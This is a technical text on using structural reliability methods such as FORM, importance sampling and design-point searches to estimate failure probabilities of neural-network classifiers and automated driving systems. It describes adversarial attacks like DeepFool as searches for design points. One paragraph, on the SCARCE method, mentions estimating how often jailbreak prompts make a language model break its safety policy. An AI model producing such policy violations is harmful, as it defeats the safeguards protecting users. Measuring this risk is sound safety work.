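Many engineers treat 0.00007 as a notional probability, useful only for comparing designs under agreed assumptions. JCSS calls this the formal interpretation. Under it, a code that assumed more scatter and permitted correspondingly higher failure probabilities would be equivalent, as in the earlier calibration example. This interpretation has the advantage of requiring no more than the data can support. But comparisons can mislead if the assumptions are wrong. If an engineer assumes normal loads for two beams and calculates β = 3.8 for both, but one carries a Gumbel load, that beam is 28 times as likely to fail as the other. JCSS adds that if the numbers had no real-world meaning,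 engineers could not update them with new data or use them to choose economic targets.

JCSS interprets the probabilities as degrees of belief. It claims that a careful analysis will be right on average over a large number of decisions, but not that the probabilities directly predict failure rates. The case for this view is practical, since someone has to decide how strong a building should be before the data exist, and a stated probability makes the judgement behind the decision explicit. But JCSS requires that the judgements not be systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, and whether they are is a factual question. JCSS suggests calibration to common practice as an adequate way to meet this condition, but calibration does not use failure rates. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, considers calibration the only practicable and politically reasonable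 way to set targets at present, despite several ambiguities.

If a calculated failure probability is a frequency, failure records can contradict it. JCSS rejects this interpretation for structural design because it would require plentiful data and an unchanging world. It accepts a conditional version, in which a structure has a certain failure probability given a set of statistical models. In *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers call such probabilities nominal or notional to emphasise that they depend on a model and the available observations. But engineers cannot ignore the frequency of failure altogether, because economic targets depend on it.

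### Which claims the records can test

Failure records for large stocks of structures can be used to test claims about orders of magnitude. With 503 failures, chance makes the American bridge failure rate uncertain by only about 4 per cent, far less than the threefold gap between the two estimates. Even excluding floods and scour, about 3 in 100,000 bridges fail each year, more than 20 times the European target converted to a yearly rate, so the target cannot be used to forecast failures in the existing American stock. The comparison does not show that new European bridges miss the target, because the American bridges are older and follow different codes, and their failure count includes bridges that only had to close.

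Failure records are far too sparse to test the target for one type of structure. Among 1,000 buildings of the same type that exactly meet it, the expected number of failures in 50 years is 0.07. If the true probability were ten times as high, there would still be a 49 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is no higher than 0.00007 would require about 41,000 buildings with no failures in 50 years. By the end of that period, the codes, materials and loads for new buildings would probably have changed.

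Larger discrepancies are easier to detect, but their causes are hard to identify. Among 1,000 beams with a mean resistance of 176, about two would fail in 50 years if the load followed a Gumbel distribution, and almost certainly none would if it were normally distributed. However, if one beam in 20 were defective, with the same loss of strength as before, about two of the 1,000 would also fail under normally distributed loads. An investigator would have to examine the failed beams to find out which explanation was correct.

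## Adversarial examples as design points of neural networks

An image classifier can recognise a photograph correctly but misclassify an altered copy that a person can't tell from the original. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. If random noise disturbs the photograph, the adversarial example closest to the original is the design point, and structural reliability methods can estimate how often the noise causes an error.

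### The score margin as a limit state function

A classifier computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns an input x₀ to class c. The limit state function is then the score margin,

g(x) = f_c(x) − max fₖ(x), with the maximum over all classes k other than c.

The margin is positive as long as class c has the highest score. Bai and colleagues use the same function with the opposite sign. In machine learning, the failure boundary g = 0 is called the decision boundary.

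Let the noise be normal and independent in each of the n inputs, with standard deviation σ. The step to standard normal space is then only a change of scale, u = (x − x₀)/σ. If the nearest misclassified input lies at distance d from x₀, the reliability index is β = d/σ, and a flat boundary gives the error probability

p = Φ(−d/σ).

For example, with d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, β is 5 and about one noisy copy in 3.5 million is misclassified. Doubling σ raises this to about one in 160.

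An attacker who can alter the image by slightly more than d = 0.5 succeeds every time, however small the probability Φ(−d/σ) that random noise causes an error.

The analyst chooses the noise distribution and so knows its tails, which isn't true of the beam's load. But the changes that rain, blur or a different camera make to an image may not resemble independent normal noise. The probability also applies to a single image that the network classifies correctly, so it excludes errors the network makes without noise.

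### DeepFool and HL-RF

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published the attack algorithm DeepFool in 2016. With two classes, its step is

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − G(uₖ)∇G(uₖ)/‖∇G(uₖ)‖².

The HL-RF step has the same second term as the DeepFool step, but its first term is only the component of uₖ along the gradient. Both steps end on the plane where the linear approximation of G at uₖ is zero. DeepFool moves to the point on that plane nearest uₖ, while HL-RF moves to the point nearest the origin, which represents the original image.

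DeepFool can therefore stop anywhere on the boundary, whereas HL-RF can stop only where u is parallel to the gradient. The limit state function G = 4 − u₁ − u₂ + u₂²/8 illustrates this difference.

| Step | DeepFool | Distance | HL-RF | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.00, 2.00) | 2.83 | (2.00, 2.00) | 2.83 |
| 2 | (2.40, 2.20) | 3.26 | (2.80, 1.40) | 3.13 |
| 3 | (2.40, 2.20) | 3.26 | (2.64, 1.72) | 3.15 |
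| Limit | (2.40, 2.20) | 3.26 | (2.71, 1.62) | 3.16 |

DeepFool's point is 3 per cent farther away than the true design point, but using it as the design point lowers the FORM probability from 0.00080 to 0.00056. With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a tangent plane for each rival class and moves to the nearest one. The original DeepFool paper describes it as a greedy method that is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

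Any successful attack gives an upper limit on d, so a poor attack makes the network look more reliable than it is. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to alter the class, usually gives a tighter limit. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it fooled networks more often than DeepFool and with smaller changes.

Rounding errors can also misdirect an attack. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, instead of that of the score margin. If the network is very confident, the computed probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and part of the gradient disappears. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attributes the tendency of such attacks to overestimate robustness to floating-point errors of this general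 kind. HL-RF failed on Breitung's logistic function for a similar reason.

Neural networks have one advantage over most structural models, which is that backpropagation computes the derivatives with respect to all inputs using only as much computation as a few network evaluations. Forward differences would take 3,073 evaluations for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs.

### How flat the boundary is

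A random direction in n dimensions has a component of about 1/√n along the importance direction α. If the boundary is flat, a random change must therefore be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it is likely to cause an error.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) for flat boundaries and for curved ones with small enough curvature. They also measured both kinds of change on networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) and ImageNet (photographs). The ratios were close to the prediction. The last column of the table gives the flat-boundary error probability when the noise is ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change.

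| Images | Inputs | √n | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.0026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.000000015 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | below 10⁻³²⁸ |

A network can withstand strong random noise and still fail under a tiny deliberate change. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset warn that general robustness to random corruption is not enough for critical applications, which need accurate failure probabilities.

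The measured ratios support the flat-boundary picture but do not establish that FORM is accurate, because the probability is very sensitive to the distance β. Lowering β by 10 per cent, from 5 to 4.5, multiplies the probability by 12.

The condition on curvature is also strict. At a sideways distance of d√n, a boundary with curvature κ in every direction lies ½κnd² from its tangent plane. This is small compared with d only if dκ is much less than 2/n, or about 0.0007 for CIFAR-10. Strong curvature in a few directions affects the tangent-plane approximation much less, because a random change has only a small component in each of them. In a later study (2018), Fawzi and co-authors found that the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

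Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk used the formula in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If a network misclassifies a fraction p of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary must lie at distance

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

An error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1 gives d = 0.23. For an ImageNet photograph, the noise has a length of about 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. The distances that attacks found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks roughly matched this prediction. Ford and co-authors concluded that the errors in noise already imply nearby adversarial examples.

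Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If p is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. It does not guarantee this for the original image, which may be farther from the boundary than its noisy copies.

Ford and co-authors' comparison needs error rates high enough to measure. If the attack missed a small error region closer to the image than the one it found, that region might add almost nothing to an error rate of 1 per cent, yet cause most of the errors once the noise is reduced.

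### Importance sampling around an attack

An adversarial example can also serve as the centre for importance sampling. Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for networks under noise. FORM and importance sampling need the most probable failure point, which the package can search for using adversarial attacks.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) compared this approach with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling. They report accurate estimates for various networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and that it cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

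For a flat boundary, we can calculate the effect of a poor attack from the earlier result for a misplaced centre. An attack that stops on the boundary at distance (1 + ε)β misses the design point by β√(2ε + ε²). With β = 4, the required sample sizes are as follows.

| Distance of the attack's point | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|
| Exact | 450 |
| 1% too far | 660 |
| 5% too far | 2,700 |
| 10% too far | 16,000 |
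| 20% too far | 630,000 |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million samples, so even the attack that is 20 per cent off saves computation, and the estimate remains unbiased. FORM does not correct for such errors, so a distance that is 10 per cent too large makes its probability estimate nearly six times too low.

Curvature plausibly explains the failure at ImageNet scale. Suppose that β = 4 and dκ = 0.001 in every direction. At the sideways distance of a typical noise sample, the boundary is then 2 per cent of d from its tangent plane for MNIST, 10 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 470 per cent for ImageNet. For ImageNet, samples centred on the adversarial example would therefore almost never be errors. Tit's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, also stresses how difficult it is to apply traditional reliability methods to complex, high-dimensional data.

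Methods that approach failure in stages may scale better. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) applied importance splitting, a relative of subset simulation, to large networks and needed few network evaluations. But they tested whether the error probability is below a critical level, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

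### Exact search in ReLU networks

For some networks, an exact search can prove that no closer error exists, which an attack cannot do. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output y = max(0, x). Once we know which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and computers can quickly find its nearest failure point with standard methods.

Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization*, represent the choice for each unit by a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input always lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then the conditions

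y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z) and y ≤ hz

force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Minimising the distance from the origin under these conditions is a mixed-integer program. A network with 40 hidden units has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns of active units. The solver rules out large groups of patterns at once by showing that none of them can contain a closer failure point than the best one found so far.

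The search then continues until it has a complete set of dominating points:

1. Find the nearest failure point a₁.
2. Exclude the half-space beyond the tangent plane at a₁ by requiring a₁·(u − a₁) < 0.
3. Find the nearest remaining failure point, exclude its half-space, and repeat until the solver proves that no failure point is left.

Structural engineers lack the last proof when they add bulges around known design points. Sampling then uses a mixture centred on these points.

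Bai and colleagues extended the method to the pooling and convolutional layers used in image networks. They proved that it is efficient when the inputs are normal and the predictor is piecewise linear, has finitely many pieces, and can exceed any threshold γ with positive probability. Efficient here means that as γ rises, the ratio of the estimator's second moment to the squared probability of exceeding γ grows no faster than a power of γ. The theorem does not cover random forests, to which they also apply the method, because a forest averages the outputs of many decision trees and that average has a largest possible value.

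A robustness test keeps the threshold at zero and reduces the noise, which is a different limit. In this limit, the older result of Sadowsky and Bucklew applies if the set of dominating points is finite. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the dominating points are the same for every σ, so the search for them only has to be done once.

### How far exact search has been tested

The 2018 tests used networks with two inputs. In one test, the failure set had two separate regions, with dominating points at distances of 4.16 and 5.51. Huang and colleagues needed about 50,000 importance samples to match the accuracy of 200,000 uniform samples over a square. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, practical only with very few inputs. By the FORM approximation, the second region contributes only about a thousandth of the failure probability, so sampling around its dominating point mainly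 prevents huge weights.

Bai and colleagues report that finding the first dominating point took between 0.2 and 0.45 seconds for two-input networks with 150 to 200 units, and that the time did not clearly increase with the number of units.

Their most realistic test used telescope data with ten features. The network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, classified 87 per cent of the test data correctly. Around one correctly classified data point, the search found 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a random forest. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. These intervals are more trustworthy than usual because the search had covered the whole failure set, but with results for only one data point, we can't tell how much the number of dominating points varies between inputs.

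Finding 217 points means solving at least 218 mixed-integer programs, including the final proof. Each point received an equal share of the samples. If one point accounted for nearly all the errors, only one sample in 217 would come from the distribution centred there, and the estimate could require up to 217 times as many samples as it would if they all came from that distribution. Bai and colleagues note that unequal shares could improve efficiency.

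Mixed-integer quadratic programs are NP-hard, so solution time can grow exponentially in the worst case, even though the number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the number of units. Image networks have thousands of inputs and often far more units than the networks in these tests.

The search can stop early when there are few inputs. The solver finds the points in order of distance, so any remaining failure lies at least as far out as the last point found. With ten inputs, a noise sample has a probability of 0.00008 of lying beyond a distance of 6, so a search that has reached that distance can have missed at most that much failure probability. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, nearly all noise samples lie beyond that distance, so the bound is useless.

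For systems too complicated to encode, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* fits a neural network to the failure set and applies dominating points to the fitted set. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability rather than an estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) argues that such bounds have limited practical use and estimates the probability itself, also using a neural network. It reports using 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling in one test, and an efficiency gain of more than 600 times for a traffic-sign classifier.

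### Estimates without a design point

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also moves away from the design point. It uses subset simulation but replaces g with a score learned from examples. A network converts each input into a short vector, and the score measures how close that vector is to the vectors of known failures. On MNIST, the mean absolute error relative to a plain Monte Carlo reference was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation with tuned settings.

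Wang and colleagues argue that choosing g by hand requires detailed knowledge of how a system fails. The argument is weak for image classifiers, because their score margin can serve as g. It is much stronger for jailbreaks, prompts that lead a language model to violate its safety policy, because text has no obvious equivalent of normal noise or of the distance to failure. For jailbreaks, the estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6 per cent on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the test cannot confirm accuracy to within a few per cent.

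The learned score needs labelled failures before estimation starts, and these are hard to collect when failures are rare. The method's theoretical guarantee limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but an estimate that is too low is usually the more dangerous error in a safety assessment.

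## Tests on automated vehicles and neural controllers

Unlike an image classifier, which makes one decision about one picture, an automated vehicle makes many decisions during a single approach to a queue, and whether it crashes also depends on the drivers around it. *Safety Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (Most, 2019) notes that road tests cannot cover the distance needed to prove a low failure probability. It proposes combining simulation with reliability methods from structural mechanics, adapted to the parameters and failure criteria of driving.

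### From a traffic scenario to a limit state function

Test engineers describe a type of traffic situation, such as a car cutting in, by its speeds, distances and lane-change timing. These parameters become the random inputs, with distributions fitted to recorded traffic. Each evaluation of g is one simulated drive.

The usual choice for g is a measure of danger minus a threshold. The measure can be a quantity such as the smallest distance between two vehicles during the drive, or the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing.

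Suppose that a car approaches another with a gap D of 75 metres on average and a standard deviation of 9. The closing speed V has a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4. Both are normal and independent, and a time to collision of 3 seconds or less counts as failure. The condition D/V ≤ 3 is the same as D − 3V ≤ 0 when the gap is closing, so one can use

g = D − 3V,

which has mean 45 and standard deviation √(9² + 12²) = 15. The reliability index is 3 and the failure probability is 0.00135. This is the two-variable beam again, with the gap as the resistance and the closing speed as the load. At the design point the gap is 58.8 metres and the closing speed 19.6 metres per second.

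The probability depends heavily on the threshold: with 2 seconds instead of 3, it falls to 0.0000025. The probability applies only to drives in which the situation occurs. If a car meets the situation once every 100 kilometres and fails with probability 0.000001 each time, it fails on average once every 100 million kilometres. A real test lets the vehicle react, so g is no longer a simple formula and the design point has to be found by a search.

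### The end of a traffic jam

SimuTech Group's case study *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* describes the most detailed application of design points to driving. Rasch and Ubben of the carmaker Daimler wrote it with Most, Bayer and Niemeier of Dynardo, which developed the reliability software optiSLang.

In the scenario, a vehicle follows another towards the back of a traffic jam on a motorway. The lead vehicle changes lane, and the following vehicle must detect the last car in the jam and brake in time. The simulation runs the real code of the vehicle's control unit on simulated sensor data. Nine inputs are continuous, including the speeds of the lead vehicle and the jam, the time of the lane change, the lead vehicle's braking and the sideways position of the vehicles. The other three are discrete: the number of lanes, the class of the lead vehicle and the direction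 in which it pulls out. The limit state function is the time to collision minus a threshold, and the study tries several thresholds.

Rasch and colleagues fitted a fast substitute model to 1,000 simulator runs and refined it in the regions that mattered most. They then ran FORM searches on this substitute from many starting points, using the earlier searches to choose each new start. They based this procedure on Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's search for multiple design points. For one failure limit, the searches found 20 failure points at different distances from the origin. Rasch and colleagues used these points as the centres of a mixture of normal densities with unit variance, a version of ISPUD with many centres.

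On the substitute model, the mixture gave nearly the same failure probabilities as plain Monte Carlo and adaptive importance sampling, which adjusts a single sampling density in several rounds. The mixture was the most efficient of the three, especially when failure was rare. On the real simulator, plain Monte Carlo would have taken too long. The two importance sampling methods again agreed closely, and the mixture needed fewer runs, about 5,000 in addition to the 1,000 used for the substitute model. With 5,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo reaches a 10 per cent error only if the failure probability is about 0.02 or higher.

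The comparison with plain Monte Carlo is good evidence that the 20 centres covered every important failure region of the substitute model. The simulator results have no such check, so both importance sampling methods could have missed the same region. According to the study, adaptive importance sampling can handle only one dominant region. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026), a general work on reliability, warns that a rapidly changing g with several local optima can lead adaptive samplers away from the design point and make them underestimate the failure probability. Repeated local searches cannot guarantee finding the important regions, although Rasch and colleagues claim that a given number of searches does.

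Dynardo also had a commercial interest in the result. Ansys' *Validation of ADAS using Reliability Analysis Methods* (2021), a brochure for the same software, makes larger claims. It says the methods let Mercedes-Benz simulate a thousandth as many scenarios as plain Monte Carlo and save 90 per cent of the time. If every run takes equally long, the saving would be 99.9 per cent, and the brochure gives no data that would explain the difference. It also calls the approach one of the validation pillars for certifying Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver takes over on request.

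### Discrete inputs in standard normal space

In standard normal space, each value of a discrete input occupies an interval on the u axis. Changing u within an interval has no effect on g, but g can jump where one interval meets the next. Such a jump puts a step in the failure boundary even if g is smooth in all the continuous inputs.

For example, suppose that one lead vehicle in ten is a lorry, which hides the jam for longer. The test vehicle fails when u₁ reaches 3 behind a lorry and when it reaches 4 behind a car. The second variable, u₂, decides the class of vehicle, with lorries above u₂ = 1.28. The true failure probability is

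0.9 × Φ(−4) + 0.1 × Φ(−3) = 0.00016.

An HL-RF search from the origin moves to (4, 0) and stops, and FORM then gives a failure probability of 0.000032, a fifth of the true value. A search that starts among the lorries first moves to (3, 0), a safe point among the cars, and then also reaches (4, 0). The failure point nearest the origin is the corner of the step, (3, 1.28), at a distance of 3.26. Using that distance in FORM would give 0.00055, more than three times the true value.

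Rasch and colleagues avoid the steps by fixing the discrete inputs and searching only over the continuous ones. They repeat the search for different combinations of the discrete values. In the lorry example, two searches would find the distances 3 and 4, and the weighted sum would be exact. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and three discrete inputs with three values each give 27.

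In the jam-end scenario, the time to collision changed almost monotonically with the inputs, so the researchers expected separate failure regions to come mainly from different combinations of the discrete values. Even with a good search, discrete inputs make sampling less efficient, because they create a stepped failure boundary that a normal density centred on one failure point fits poorly. In the study, problems with discrete inputs needed more runs than purely continuous ones to reach similar accuracy.

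### The substitute model and misplaced centres

The real simulator gave a much larger failure probability than the substitute model. A small error near the failure boundary can cause such a difference. In the example with the 75-metre gap, a substitute that overestimates the time to collision by 0.2 seconds would register a failure only when the true time is 2.8 seconds or less. This lowers the calculated failure probability from 0.00135 to 0.00054. Running more samples on the substitute would not reveal the error, however many were added.

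In their applications, Rasch and colleagues therefore always run the importance sampling on the simulator itself. They can still take the centres from the substitute, because a misplaced centre does not bias the estimate.

They tested this on the substitute with a limit of 0.5 seconds, by changing the limit in the FORM searches but not in the sampling. Moving the centres into the failure region made more samples fail and reduced the number needed for a 10 per cent error, while moving them into the safe region increased the number needed. The estimated probability was accurate in both cases. They attribute the saving to the larger number of failing samples, but the beam with β = 3 shows that this explanation holds only for small shifts.

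| Distance of the centre from the origin | Samples that fail | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 760 |
| 3 (design point) | 50% | 340 |
| 4 | 84% | 520 |
| 5 | 98% | 2,400 |

When the sampling centres are far inside the failure region, nearly every sample fails, but the few that land close to the boundary carry very large weights. So an engineer who would rather place the centres too far into the region than not far enough still shouldn't push them in as far as possible.

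### Learning an upper bound on the crash probability

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) address the risk of missing failure regions by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Their method, Deep-PrAE, requires only a record of whether each simulated drive failed.

The bound relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. The analyst orients the inputs so that larger values are more dangerous, and assumes that increasing any input never turns a failure into a safe outcome. In the two-car example, if a drive with a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second is safe, the assumption implies that every drive with a longer gap and a lower closing speed is also safe.

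The method has two stages:

1. Simulate a batch of drives. Each safe one rules out failure in the whole box between it and the origin. The true failure set must lie outside all the boxes. Train a neural network to separate failed drives from safe ones, then shift its threshold until the region it calls safe lies entirely within the boxes.
2. Find all dominating points of the region that the network calls failure, with the mixed-integer search used for ReLU classifiers. Sample around them and estimate the probability of that region.

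The learned region contains the true failure set, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability p. The second stage evaluates the network instead of the simulator, so each sample takes little compute. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate rarely falls more than a chosen fraction below p, and that the number of samples needed grows only as a power of log(1/p).

Their proof assumes normal inputs. A longer paper on the method, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, extends it to most light-tailed distributions. Independent inputs with heavier tails could first be transformed to standard normal space, which preserves the order of each input's values and therefore monotonicity.

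Arief and colleagues' "lazy learner" skips the network and uses the boxes directly. Its rough boundary has many unnecessary dominating points. In a test with two inputs, it had 64, while the network had the correct number, two. Cross-entropy sampling with a single normal density found only one of the two points. It underestimated the failure probability by about half, although its estimated relative error was below 5 per cent in most cases. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a version of subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30 to 40 per cent too low. The researchers could be certain of these errors because they knew the failure set and could calculate a reliable reference value.

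In the driving test, an automated car follows a car whose human driver accelerates and brakes at random for 60 seconds. The driver takes a new normally distributed action every 4 seconds, which gives 15 inputs. The automated car fails if the gap between the cars falls below zero. The design point here is a complete driving history, like the design-point excitation of a structure under random load.

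| Driving test | Lazy learner | Deep-PrAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating points in one setting | 5,644 | 42 |
| Time to find them | about 4 times as long | – |
| Relative error of the estimated bound | about 3 times as high | – |

Plain Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs produced no crash in any setting. Arief and colleagues estimate that Deep-PrAE needs about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. Its upper bound on the crash probability would then have a relative error of about 1 per cent. This figure covers only sampling error, not how far the bound lies above the true probability.

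That distance can be large when there are many inputs. With 15 inputs, even a safe drive with every input two standard deviations from the origin rules out failure for only half of its quadrant's probability. Proving a crash probability of 10⁻⁸ requires safe drives whose boxes together cover almost all of the quadrant's probability.

Arief and colleagues report that the network gave tighter upper bounds than the lazy learner. But the threshold rule makes the network's failure region contain everything outside the boxes, so with the same first-stage drives, the network's exact probability cannot be lower than the lazy learner's. The reported advantage must come from sampling error, different first-stage drives, or an experiment that did not enforce the rule exactly. In the last case, the guarantee would not cover the reported numbers.

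The guarantee may not hold in the driving test, because Arief and colleagues describe the scenario only as close to monotonic. A lead car that brakes hard early may slow the car behind it and make later braking less dangerous. Arief and colleagues also had no reference value for the crash probability. They conclude that subset simulation and cross-entropy sampling with one normal density underestimated it, judging from the higher estimates of two other methods without guarantees. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than that from the two-input test.

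### Neural controllers

The automated car in that test follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes acceleration from speeds and distances. The only neural network in the test learns the failure set rather than controlling the car. The jam-end study treats the control code as a black box and does not report whether any of it is learned. Neither study therefore shows how design-point methods perform when a neural network is driving.

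A brief search found no other study that applies FORM or SORM to driver assistance or collision avoidance, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Yang and Bärgman (2025) instead examine importance sampling and active sampling for simulated tests of driver assistance, because the number of crash scenarios to simulate grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

An exact search is much harder for a controller than for a classifier. Suppose a controller with 100 ReLUs makes a decision every tenth of a second. In a 60-second drive it makes 600 decisions, each of which affects the next, so the mixed-integer program may need up to 60,000 on-off variables, hundreds of times more than in Bai and colleagues' timing tests. The vehicle's motion would also have to be piecewise linear, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. Deep-PrAE avoids both problems because it searches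 only its own classifier, which the analyst can keep small. But it needs the monotonicity assumption, which is harder to justify for a neural controller because a network that brakes correctly for a car 40 metres away may fail to do so for one 45 metres away.

### Where an estimate would enter a safety case

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the development and approval of BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

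The framework is meant to avoid the "approval trap", in which a manufacturer builds a vehicle first and then tries to prove its safety by driving. Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle does at least as well would take 200 million miles without an accident.

BMW's engineers list hazardous scenarios, design redundant systems to handle them, and collect data on each component and on the traffic. A stochastic simulation then combines the uncertainties in these data into an estimate of the remaining risk. At this stage, a design-point estimate would supply the probability of a collision in one scenario, and the engineers would combine it with the scenario's frequency and the severity of the injuries.

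Werling and colleagues illustrate the advantage of estimating each sensor's failure probability separately. In their example, a car brakes only if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. After allowing for the limited data, they estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail in the same encounter is 0.000011. Testing the whole system as a black box would require about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate.

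The saving depends on independence, as it did for the parallel system of two beams. If spray from the road blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability rises to about 0.00011, ten times as high. A sample of 1,000 encounters has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an event. The framework assumes independence only for a first analysis and handles dependent performance in a separate step.

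### What simulation leaves open

Rasch and colleagues warn that the calculated failure rate depends strongly on the assumed distribution type, scatter and correlations of the inputs. The distribution type has the same effect here as for the beam, but correlation can matter even more. In the table, the gap and closing speed from the 75-metre example remain normally distributed, with the same means and standard deviations.

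| Correlation between gap and closing speed | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00135 |
| 0.5 | 0.000016 |
| −0.5 | 0.0068 |

A positive correlation means that drivers tend to keep longer gaps when they are closing faster, and a negative one means that they tend to keep shorter gaps. The highest probability is more than 400 times the lowest, and running more simulations would not determine which one is right.

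Recorded traffic can help, and scenario-based methods of the kind discussed in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (2023) generate some of their tests from it. But, as with structural loads, there are few records of the conditions where failures occur. If the design point has a closing speed four standard deviations above average, 10,000 recorded approaches contain on average 0.3 that are at least as fast. A list of scenarios also leaves out situations that nobody has recorded or thought of, so the total failure rate doesn't include failures in them.

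The simulator may also be wrong. Running the real control code removes one source of error, but the code still receives sensor data from a model. In the jam-end study, the substitute model gave a much lower failure probability than the simulator it approximated, and the researchers noticed because they could run both. The simulator may differ from the road in the same way, but measuring that difference requires real drives close to the failure boundary, which are rare in traffic and dangerous to stage.

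## Discontinuous and nonsmooth failure boundaries in learned systems

The jam-end study could search for design points because the time to collision changes gradually with most of its inputs. Many learned systems have a less smooth limit state function g. It can be nonsmooth in four ways, each of which interferes with a different step of the calculation.

| Departure | Typical source | What breaks |
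|---|---|---|
| Kink: the slope of g changes abruptly | Networks built from ReLUs | The curvature correction, and searches that cross the kink |
| Jump: the value of g changes abruptly | Control code that switches between manoeuvres, discrete inputs | Extrapolation from the gradient to the boundary |
| Flat region: g does not change | A test that records only "crash" or "no crash" | The search direction, and the thresholds of subset simulation |
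| Internal randomness: the same input can pass or fail | A controller that picks some actions at random | The boundary itself |

Plain Monte Carlo still works in all four cases, and importance sampling does too if it is given good centres, because both methods need only a record of whether each run failed.

### Kinks

Suppose a system fails when u₁ ≥ 3 + |u₂|. The failure set is a right-angled wedge with its tip at the design point, (3, 0). After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, failure requires two independent standard normal variables to both exceed 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. The exact failure probability is Φ(−3/√2)² ≈ 0.00029, while FORM gives Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135, nearly five times as much. On a smooth boundary, FORM's relative error settles at a fixed value as failure becomes rarer, but here it keeps growing. With the tip at 5, FORM's estimate is about seven times the true value.

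SORM does not help. The Hessian is zero on each face of the wedge, so the correction factor is 1. The second derivative does not exist at the tip, and a numerical estimate of the curvature there with step h gives 2/h for any h.

| Step h | Estimated curvature | Breitung's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00051 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.00017 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.000055 |

Some step between 0.1 and 1 gives the right answer, but we can't identify it without already knowing that answer. The HL-RF search also cycles once it leaves the line u₂ = 0, alternating between the safe points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), much as it cycled for the steel frame with abrupt yielding. The kink doesn't affect importance sampling centred on (3, 0). A quarter of the samples fall in the failure region, and about 1,100 samples are enough for a 10 per cent error, compared with 348,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

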